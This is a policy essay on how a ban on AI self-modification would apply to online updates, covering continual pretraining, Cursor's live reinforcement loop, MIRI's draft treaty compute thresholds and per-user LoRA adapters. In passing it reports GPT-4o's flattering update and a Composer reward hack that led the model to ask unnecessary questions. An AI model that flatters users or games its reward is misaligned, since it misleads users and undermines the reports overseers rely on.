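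The reply is less effective for GPT-4o, because people at OpenAI chose to approve that version, even though they misjudged it. The reply undermines the claim that the developer chose every change, but it doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, since a company that releases changes without looking at them is arguably more to blame for the results. A developer can be responsible for an update whose effects nobody at the company examined, and those are the updates that a ban on self-modification could sensibly cover.

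After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. Approving the result of each update is practical at five major updates a year but would be much harder at Cursor's pace.

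## Rolling continual pretraining: new knowledge or new skill

A language model's knowledge ends around the time its developers stopped collecting text for it. They can update it by resuming its pretraining on newer text, as often as every month. The model predicts the next word of each passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. Unlike the April update to GPT-4o, this requires no ratings or reward rule. A ban that exempted this training would let chatbots keep up with the news. It might also let them become better at programming and mathematics, because the same training can add both knowledge and skills.

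### Resuming training without forgetting

Developers usually start pretraining with a large step size, or learning rate, so the model learns quickly, then shrink it towards the end, often to about a tenth of its peak, so the model can settle. By then the steps are too small for the model to learn much from new text. If developers simply raise the rate again, training on the new text overwrites part of what the model had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

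*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) describes updating models by raising the learning rate, lowering it again during the new training, and mixing in some of the old text (called replay). Old text made up 5% of the mixture when the new text was also in English, and 25% when it was in German. On average, the updated models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the text, using a fraction of the computing. The largest model had 10 billion weights, and the researchers tried that size only on the easier English update.

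Replay works because a model usually has many ways to fit a new fact, and only some of them preserve the old ones. Suppose a model answers an old question correctly when two weights sum to 2, and both weights are 1. A new fact requires the first weight to be 3. Training on the new fact alone leaves the weights at 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the old answer is wrong. If the training data also includes the old question, training lowers the second weight to −1 and both answers are right. Newer methods choose the old text more carefully. *When to Review* (2026) schedules each example separately, because models forget some examples much faster than others.

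### Eleven years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated keeping a model up to date with the web for over a decade. It used 114 monthly snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model with 3 billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from the earliest snapshot. It then trained on the others one at a time, using the same number of tokens from each, without access to later snapshots. In the shorter runs, each update used just under a billion tokens.

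The alternative was to retrain from scratch about every two years. That took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many tokens as the longer continual runs. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. They measured both against a model retrained on all the snapshots.

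Without replay, the updated models' perplexity on earlier months was about 8.5% above the yardstick. The gap disappeared when half of each month's training text came from older snapshots and the peak learning rate fell gradually over the years. On text from the current month, this version's perplexity was 1.6% above the yardstick, and the retrained series' was 3.8% above. This comparison somewhat favours monthly updates, because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year out of date. In the shorter runs, a newly retrained model beat a continually updated one trained on the same number of tokens.

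Training on the later snapshots improved general ability only slightly. On 22 standard tasks, the model scored 48.5 after the 2013 snapshot alone. After the other 113 snapshots, the best continual method scored 50.1 and the fully retrained model scored 50.6. Any one of those monthly updates would presumably pass a capability-gain test, although a larger model might learn more from the same text.

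The right amount of old text depended heavily on the subject. The table shows perplexity relative to the yardstick on test material from around the date of each update.

| Test material | No old text | Half old text | Equal shares from every month so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |
| Documentation for NumPy | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
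| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| Changed facts on Wikipedia | +2.6% | +2.9% | +3.9% |

PyTorch and NumPy are both programming libraries, but PyTorch dates from 2016 and NumPy from 1995. Replaying old text hurt performance on PyTorch because much of that text predated the library. The most useful snapshots for mathematics questions were from before February 2016, so a new month of ordinary web pages probably adds little mathematics that older pages lacked.

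### News, code and mathematics

A ban could try to permit a "knowledge refresh" and forbid "skill acquisition". Training on a month of news should then be allowed, since it mostly adds names, events and results. Training on a month of code should mostly be forbidden, because programs demonstrate how to solve problems. But code also contains facts, such as the new name of a function, and a coding assistant that lacks them will write programs that no longer run. Mathematics papers are even harder to classify, because a theorem is a fact but its proof may contain a method that works on many other problems.

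The training program treats all three alike. Its loss for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word, whether that word is a new prime minister's surname or part of the next step in a proof. The loss is 4.6 if *p* is 1% and 0.7 if *p* is 50%.

Models do seem to learn facts and procedures from different kinds of document. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For 55% of the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced the smaller model's response. This almost never happened for mathematical questions. The same documents tended to influence answers to different mathematical questions of the same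 type, such as finding the slope of a line, because they showed the procedure. Code was strongly over-represented among these documents, so training on a month of code may also improve a model's mathematics.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two more strictly by using invented facts and an invented skill. The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorise. The skill was combining table lookups in a branching order, which the model had previously learned to do only in sequence. A student model produced its own attempts, and a teacher model that had either the extra facts or the extra skill corrected them word by word. Students of the teachers with the extra skill solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar branching patterns, up from under 1%, while students of the teachers with extra facts answered only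 13% of simple questions about those facts.

This separation looks promising for a ban, but it depended on the training method. The original method does little to raise the probability of a word that the student almost never predicts, and an unknown fact usually involves such a word. When Tang and Yang switched to a loss that penalises the student for missing the teacher's likely words, the student learned much more of the factual knowledge. Ordinary next-word training resembles the second method, because it raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the text.

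*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports that learning facts and learning skills change a model's weights in nearly unrelated directions, which might let an inspector identify skill learning from the weights alone. But the facts were learned by training on examples and the skills by reinforcement learning, so the difference may reflect the method more than the content. Next-word training on a mathematics paper would produce a single weight change containing both facts and skills.

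### What a refresh does to old abilities

A refresh that adds only facts may still do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model on question-and-answer pairs and varied how many of the answers were new to it. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated tries. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to use familiar ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its false answers to other questions increased in proportion.

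The damage came mostly from long training. The researchers trained one version only on unknown facts. When they stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions on which the original model had been most reliable, but this fell to 55.8% when they continued until it had memorised everything. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible explanation, that newly learned answers become more likely even where they don't belong. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the model then learns few of the new facts.

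Resumed pretraining on ordinary web pages seems gentler than the short question-and-answer training that produced these results. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on pages that Common Crawl collected after the models' original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. The researchers kept pages whose addresses also appeared in older snapshots because a company updating a real model would face the same overlap. About 30–40% of the addresses were new to the archive, so the training text included a good deal of replay.

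Many answers changed in each direction, which the averages don't show. In the most successful case, 25.3% of true-or-false answers about later events went from wrong to right, while 13.1% went from right to wrong. Across all the training runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes are presumably lucky or unlucky guesses.

Each model's average score for general skills, measured over 13 standard tasks, moved by less than one percentage point. But all six models improved on a test of difficult science questions, one of them by four points, and one model lost six points on a test of common sense. The researchers tested one model at nine learning rates. Its recall of news peaked at a rate of 0.00003 and had collapsed at ten times that rate, where its general ability was still rising. The same month of text can therefore do more to update a model's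 knowledge or more to improve its skills, depending on the learning rate, which an inspector couldn't determine from the text.

### Composer's extra training on code

Cursor's Composer 2 is a much clearer example of new skill. Cursor continued pretraining the Kimi K2.5 model on a large dataset of mostly code. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench and the finished Composer 2 scored 61.3, though that gain also reflects later reinforcement learning.

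An experiment on a smaller model suggests that the extra pretraining mattered. Cursor's researchers gave copies of the model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting Cursor's own code, the higher its reward after reinforcement learning. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar case at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which resumed a model's pretraining on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became significantly better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

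Even here, a ban that distinguishes new knowledge from new skill would be hard to apply. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the purpose of this pretraining as improving the model's "knowledge and latent coding ability", so Cursor could truthfully have applied for permission to refresh its model's knowledge without mentioning coding ability. Because that ability is latent, some of it may appear only after reinforcement learning, and a regulator's test immediately after the pretraining could miss it.

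### Limits on sources and tests of skills

The simplest response to these difficulties is to regulate the training text. A regulator could permit updates from news sites, encyclopaedias and official records, and require a licence for large collections of code or mathematics. An inspector could check the text before training starts, without predicting the effects of training on it. This rule would easily have covered Composer's training.

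But a list of sources would be a rough filter, since news sites also explain how to do things and programming forums also report facts. It might also make the refresh less effective by excluding educational pages, which teach methods as well as facts. Öncel and colleagues trained only on pages that a filter had rated as educational. Six billion tokens of the highest-rated pages worked about as well as 40 billion from a broader selection.

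A regulator could instead test skills that are supposed to stay the same. *PALoRA* (2026) describes a training method meant to add new facts without weakening skills chosen in advance, in this case school mathematics, short Python programs and science questions. The method identifies the part of the model's weight space that those skills depend on and protects it during training. The researchers then test the skills again. A ban would mostly target gains in skill rather than losses, but the same before-and-after comparison can detect either.

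Öncel and colleagues report a result that could count as a pass. They set a margin of one percentage point and found, with 90% confidence, that the average change across their models was between −0.1 and +0.7 points. A regulator would need to apply such a margin to each skill separately, because the four-point gain in science barely affected the average. To find latent ability, the regulator could also give the old and new checkpoints the same short course of reinforcement learning before testing them, much as Cursor did with its smaller model. The extra training would make a monthly test far more expensive, and the test would still miss any skill not on its list.

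Source limits and skill tests together could probably distinguish training on a month of news from Composer's training on code. They would not settle how to treat training on a month of mathematics papers, because the most valuable new knowledge in mathematics is often a new method.

### When models write the web

Resumed pretraining also complicates the training-signal test, because many web pages now contain text written by models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages open to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

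In next-word training, the text is both the data and the standard of correctness, so a model that trains on a page it wrote gets its whole training signal from its own output. That wasn't true of Composer or GPT-4o. But most AI text on the web comes from other models. If one company's models had written a quarter of that text, they would account for about 6% of pages, and earlier versions would have written many of those. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes thousands of models drawing on and adding to a shared pool of text. This is closer to AI improving other AI, as in ControlAI's rule, than to one system improving itself. People also decide which AI text to publish, and often edit it.

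An inspector couldn't reliably sort the pages either. Visokay and colleagues corrected statistically for their detectors' mistakes, which gives a good estimate of the total but doesn't show which pages the detectors got wrong. Their method also doesn't identify which model wrote a page. A strict training-signal test would therefore cover nearly any model that trains on recent web pages, and the company's only practical way to comply would be to stop using those pages.

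It's also doubtful that this feedback makes models more capable. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The later models predicted real text noticeably worse and sometimes produced text that the original model never would have. The researchers called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one passage in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a sample of 1,000 passages has about a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

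Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new web pages usually join old ones instead of replacing them. In their experiments, small language models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. Every generation adds the same amount of error when data is replaced, so ten generations add ten units, but when data accumulates the contributions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.64.

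The dispute over model collapse is partly about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers and argued that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers discarding all their real data. They still considered the loss of rare material a serious risk. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites less reassuring work, in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, or accumulating data only delays it. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the sources are stable, and a model trained entirely on another model's output can avoid collapse if the other model learns only from stable sources. Keeping a good supply of human text seems wise on any of these accounts, and replaying data from snapshots made before 2022 would provide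 one.

But some developers may not have the old text or may not be allowed to use it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model can replace the original pretraining data in replay without loss of performance. A company that used this method for half of each update would fail the training-signal test far more clearly than one that trained only on crawled web text, even though the generated half would be meant to keep the model as it was.

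## A draft treaty that counts training computation

A regulator could count the arithmetic used to train a model instead of judging what the model has learned or who wrote the text it learned from. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that works this way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The treaty doesn't ban self-improvement as such, but it defines training much more exactly than the other proposals define self-improvement. Its effect on online updates can therefore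 be worked out mostly by arithmetic, though deciding which updates to add together requires judgment.

### What counts as a training run

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by another method of search or learning. Its examples include pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning. The definition applies regardless of who starts the process, where the data come from or whether the model is in use at the time. Cursor's live loop and a monthly refresh on new web pages therefore both count as training. Updating a spam filter's word scores probably counts too. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

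Limits on the size of a run narrow this down considerably.

| Computation in one run | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Nothing |
| Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | A report beforehand, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, in post-training | A ban |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in any training | A ban |

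The draft treaty defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, plus all further training of models that existed before the treaty. A large update to an existing model would therefore fall under the lower ban, even if its developers called the update pretraining.

Prompting isn't training under this definition, because it doesn't change the parameters. The draft also excludes it by name from the "methods used to create frontier models". The role of that phrase is clearer in a variant of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where *Article VIII* restricts research that improves these methods and the definition in *Article II* exempts better prompts. The training limits wouldn't cover the customer-service agent that Tablan and colleagues built, although its stored lessons made it much more successful. Scher and colleagues are aware of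 this gap and want the treaty's technical agency to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better.

### Why count operations?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal. But developers can know a model's abilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They can estimate the computation before they start, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. The limits on computation are in effect a capability-gain test that a regulator applies before training, with computation as a proxy for the gain.

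Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI chose limits well below what the leading models had used. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost around a million dollars. By 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than ten times that much computation. The *Summary* kept the limits unchanged.

### Adding up a five-hour loop

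Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the model forward, and the other four work out the gradient. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these active parameters count:

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Older online learners are far below the draft treaty's limits. If Google's click predictor learned from ten billion examples a day and changed 300 weights for each example, it would take about 1.5 million years to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

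Cursor doesn't publish the figures needed to do the same calculation for Composer, so this estimate assumes that the model has 32 billion active parameters and trains on 5 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle. One cycle then uses 6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>9</sup>), or about 9.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the reporting threshold, so Cursor could run each cycle without reporting it.

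The total grows quickly, however. It passes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in the eleventh cycle, after a little over two days, and 10<sup>23</sup> in the 105th, after about 22 days. If the loop continued for seven months, the total would pass 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold above which the draft treaty bans any training.

The sum leaves out the computation that produced the model's answers. In simulated reinforcement learning, this would naturally count as training. In live learning, the company also needs those answers to serve its customers, and the draft has no rule for computation with two purposes. Counting this computation would add two operations per weight for each token and bring each cycle to about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The total would then pass 10<sup>22</sup> after 40 hours and 10<sup>23</sup> after about 16 days.

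### Where does one run end?

The treaty's fifteen articles contain no rule for adding up successive or parallel runs, and the definition of a training run doesn't specify when one ends and the next begins. But the definition does include "iterative self-play", in which a model trains on repeated games against itself, and large hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many trial versions with different settings. If either can be a single run, a regulator could argue that 105 cycles of Cursor's loop are also a single run.

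The treaty also forbids chip owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid monitoring, but it has no equivalent rule for splitting up training. Its list of restricted research includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This might cover a developer who divided a large run to stay under the thresholds, but it wouldn't obviously cover Cursor, which keeps its cycles short because the method needs fresh data.

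The purpose of the limits favours adding up the computation used in successive updates. According to Scher and colleagues, the 10<sup>23</sup> limit exists because a treaty can't stop people from using the many models that are already public, but can stop large modifications, and a large modification is still large when made in 105 steps. Without an adding rule, the limits would also be easy to avoid, because training programs routinely save a checkpoint and resume from it later. A developer could divide a forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP into just over 100 pieces and report none of them. The treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At the training speed Scher and colleagues estimate, each piece would take about a week on that many chips, and the whole series two years.

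The choice of reading matters because the draft treats training that exceeds the limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. Responses range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. A company should be able to tell whether its 105th routine update exceeds the limits.

### Ten million small runs

Parallel updates are harder to classify. Suppose a company gives each of 10 million users a personal adapter on a frozen model with 8 billion weights, and trains each adapter on a million tokens. By the same formula, training one adapter takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/200,000 of the reporting limit. Together, the adapters take 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly five times the limit above which post-training is banned.

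The formula somewhat overestimates the computation needed to train adapters. Two of its six operations per weight calculate how the weight should change, and the training program can skip these for frozen weights. That leaves about four operations per weight and lowers the total to roughly 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is still over the limit.

But no single model has received all that training. Cursor's training accumulates in one model because each cycle starts from the weights that the previous one produced, whereas one user's adapter contains none of the training that went into another's. If the company trained every adapter again each night, it would take about 570 years for any one to accumulate 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. There is little reason to add the adapters' training runs together under a treaty aimed at preventing one extremely capable model.

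### Writing an adding rule

One possible rule would count all the training since the treaty took effect that contributed to a model's present weights, including the training of earlier models it was built from. Another would count all of a company's training.

| What the regulator adds up | Cursor-like loop | 10 million adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each run counts alone | Below every limit | Below every limit |
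| All training in a model's ancestry | Needs approval after about two days, banned after 22 | Below every limit |
| All training by one company | Needs approval after about two days, banned after 22 | Banned |

The ancestry rule fits the treaty's purpose better. California's SB 53 is a partial precedent because it includes fine-tuning in its 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP definition of a frontier model, according to a reader's comment on MIRI's post about the thresholds. The draft lets the technical agency revise technical definitions unless the United States or China objects, so the agency could probably adopt such a rule without amending the treaty.

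Developers could still try to keep a new model from inheriting the computation of earlier ones. A developer could train many copies of a model separately and average their weights, so the rule would need to add up the computation from every copy. If the company with 10 million adapters merged them into its shared model, that model would inherit the full 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A developer could also train a new model on an old one's answers, which passes on abilities without any weights. To prevent this, the rule would have to count the computation behind the training data as well. But AI text is now so common on the web that nearly every new model would inherit some of the computation behind other developers' models.

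A limit on a company's total training computation avoids some of these problems, but a large company could exceed it by training thousands of unrelated spam filters and translation tools. A company could also get under the limit by splitting into subsidiaries or having customers train their own adapters.

The treaty would be easier to enforce on the loop than on the adapters. By the draft's estimate of chip speed, finishing a Cursor-like cycle in five hours takes at least 54 H100s, so the chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would already be verifying total chip use and could keep a running count. One H100 could train an adapter in under a minute. Another commenter on MIRI's post thought even a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, would be very impractical to enforce. Training an adapter takes about 2,000 times less computation than that.

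### Approvals, techniques and exemptions

With an ancestry rule, a Cursor-like loop would need approval to continue past the second day. The developer would have trouble applying, because the draft requires it to submit all training code and data before the run begins, when later user sessions don't exist yet. The technical agency can approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, but the draft doesn't extend this to data that users haven't produced. The agency's staff would also have supervised access to the data, which for a code editor means customers' private programs.

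The alternative is for inspectors to approve each cycle separately, every five hours. The variant in Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires no on-site approval and lets a run go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days. That wait would be manageable for a major release, but a loop like Cursor's would complete 144 cycles in that time. Either version would probably end live training of large models in practice, well before total computation reached the prohibited level.

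Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP must also use only techniques on an approved list. The list is partly a way to detect secret research, since a new algorithm in a declared run would be evidence that someone had developed it illegally. Cursor's policy gradient method is old enough that it would presumably be on the list. Fixing a reward hack might take longer, because changing the reward changes the training procedure and might need its own approval. The engineers who stopped Composer from asking unnecessary questions might have had to wait for approval while the model got worse.

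Such a list could help with self-modification too, by restricting how a system learns as well as how much. But it covers techniques, not who chooses them. If an AI agent redesigned a training recipe using only approved techniques, the list would allow it. YouTube's Gemini agents might do this when they switch to a different standard optimiser. The list also doesn't apply below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

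Finally, the technical agency can exempt activities it considers safe, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempt runs can even exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, under supervision. Video recommenders are plausible candidates for exemption, though PLUM might raise questions because it began as a general language model. A coding agent is a much less likely candidate, because Scher and colleagues want reviewers to check that developers aren't training models to automate AI research, and programming is a large part of that research.

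### Does computation track capability?

Training computation is a reasonable guide to a model's ability when developers pretrain models with similar methods and data. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms or data can make a model trained with less computation outperform one trained with more, and that the effect of computation is less certain after pretraining. Online updates happen after pretraining, so they are among the cases where computation is the least reliable guide.

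Kongsilp's shopping models show how weak the link between computation and capability can be, since runs with identical code and settings ended up either competent or nearly useless. The runs had presumably used similar amounts of computation when their results diverged early in training. Total computation also never falls, so a recommender that retrains to keep up with changing tastes adds to its total every day without necessarily becoming more capable. A Cursor-like loop would reach the ban after 22 days regardless of how much its model had improved, if at all.

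Training computation works better as an upper limit on how much a model could have changed. With fixed algorithms and data, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP can improve a model only so much. A running total is therefore useful for deciding when to test a model again, but less suitable as the sole ground for banning an update.

The ceiling rises as algorithms improve, which is the main reason the treaty restricts research as well as training. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. In a December 2025 post, MIRI suggested that the yearly rate for catching up with existing models might be as high as 60-fold. A legislature that copied the treaty's limits without its research restrictions would have to keep lowering the limits to hold ability constant. A limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 10<sup>20</sup>, the level the commenter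 thought impractical to enforce, in about four years at the slower rate and just over one year at the faster.

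## Personal adapters on a frozen model

A company can personalise a language model by training a small adapter for each user while keeping the model's main weights frozen. A ban on self-modification might exempt this because the model that regulators assessed is still in place. Whether the exemption makes sense depends on how an adapter affects the model's calculations and what the company does with it afterwards.

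### Low-rank adaptation

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights, the matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

Training adjusts only *B* and *A*. *B* starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes it.

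If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.78% as many as *W*. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) found a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public adapters. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes when stored as one base model with a hundred adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

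A small adapter can still change every weight in a layer. Suppose *W* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (3, 1). Then *BA* has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and *W* + *BA* has rows (4, 1) and (6, 3), so all four weights differ from the originals. For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (1, 1) to (5, 9). The low rank forces the second row of *BA* to be a multiple of the first, but it doesn't restrict how many weights change or by how much.

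### One base, many users

A company can merge an adapter into the model by calculating *W* + *BA* once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model answers as fast as the original. If the company has kept *B* and *A*, it can subtract *BA* to recover *W*, apart from rounding errors. But a merged model contains only one user's adapter, so each user would need a separate copy of the model.

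*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that instead shares one base among thousands of adapters. The server keeps the adapters in ordinary memory. For each batch of requests, it copies the required adapters to the graphics chip, which calculates *Wx* for all the users together and *BAx* separately for each. In the example layer, the adapter increases the number of multiplications by only 0.78%, though moving adapters also takes time. To remove someone's adapter, the server just stops applying it.

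Companies use adapters commercially, but mostly for apps and business customers. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes hundreds in use at an unnamed company. Cerebras sells a service that can apply a different adapter to each request, and Microsoft lets developers train adapters for a language model built into Windows. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offered something similar for the model on its phones and computers. Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so developers had to retrain it when the base model changed. Support ended with version 27 of the operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

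### From private adapters to eight numbers

The best-known design for individual users is One PEFT Per User. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, means training a small number of weights. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, on each of seven tasks using other people's data. For each task, they then trained private adapters for the 100 users with the longest histories. The average history ranged from 56 items for movie tagging to 960 for product ratings.

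The researchers compared adapters with retrieval, which finds relevant items in the user's history and puts them in the prompt.

| Task and measure | No personalisation | One retrieved item | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 47.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.7% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
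| Rewritten tweets (word overlap with the user's version) | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

Retrieval did better than the adapter on two of these tasks and worse on the other two, yet a test based on whether weights change would restrict only the adapter. The adapter had a clearer advantage when the history was mostly irrelevant. When the task was to choose the right citation for a researcher, irrelevant history reduced retrieval's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the adapter's stayed at 68.3%.

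Newer systems avoid training a full adapter for each person. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, consider such training on a phone infeasible for the best models that fit there. Their network, developed at Google, instead reads examples of a user's writing and outputs an adapter. It uses the phone's own language model to read the examples, so the frozen model helps determine the change to its own behaviour. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a similar method that starts from a user profile. The phone computes no gradients to produce the adapter, so a ban that defined modification as training might not cover it.

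In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues at Samsung measured how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They found 32 directions of change in one group of users' adapters that accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions accounted for under 1%. They then built a system in which shared components provide most of the personalisation and training adjusts only eight numbers per user, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter. The system outperformed private adapters and seven other methods on all 12 measures.

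### The case for a safe harbour

Several arguments support a safe harbour for personal adapters, meaning a legal exemption for anyone who meets set conditions. A regulator could compare files to confirm that the base model was the one it had assessed, and the original test results would still apply to everyone without an adapter. A flattering adapter would also reach only one person, unlike OpenAI's flattering update, which reached ChatGPT users in general.

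The company could also remove a bad adapter quickly. For example, deleting the adapters from Kongsilp's failed shopping models would have restored the original model. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes software that gives each version of an adapter its own record, so a company can evaluate it and go back to an earlier one. Deleting an adapter doesn't undo actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email.

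An adapter can't hold much new knowledge either. In 263 runs, Mind Lab trained adapters to memorise invented entries. Recall was nearly perfect up to about one token per 1,000 trained numbers and collapsed beyond about one per 100. At the lower rate, an adapter with 4.19 million numbers could hold around 4,200 tokens, or a few pages of text.

### The loophole

The regulator tested only *W*, but the user's answers come from *W* + *BA*, so an unchanged base is less reassuring than it seems. The base can also include earlier adapters. In One PEFT Per User, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter to teach Llama-2 the task and merged it into the base before training the private adapters. A company could repeatedly merge an adapter, call the result the new base and train another, and every round would be exempt.

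Adapters from different users can also be combined. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that build a new user's adapter from pieces of other people's. It also cites a method that pools adapters trained on separate devices, which did better than training only on each device. Pooling removes the limit on rank that keeps each adapter small. The sum of 256 adapters of rank 16 can have rank 4,096, so it can make any change to the example layer that full training could.

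An average of many adapters would mostly preserve what users have in common. Tan and colleagues measured the similarity between users' adapters on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and generally found values of 0.4 to 0.7. The average of 1,000 equally large adapters would be about 71% as large as a single one if every pair had a similarity of 0.5, but only about 3% as large if they were unrelated. Some of the measured similarity may come from shared starting values, but the Samsung result also suggests that users' adapters have a lot in common. A company that merged such an average into its base model would have made an ordinary shared update, much like one of Cursor's, even though each individual adapter was exempt.

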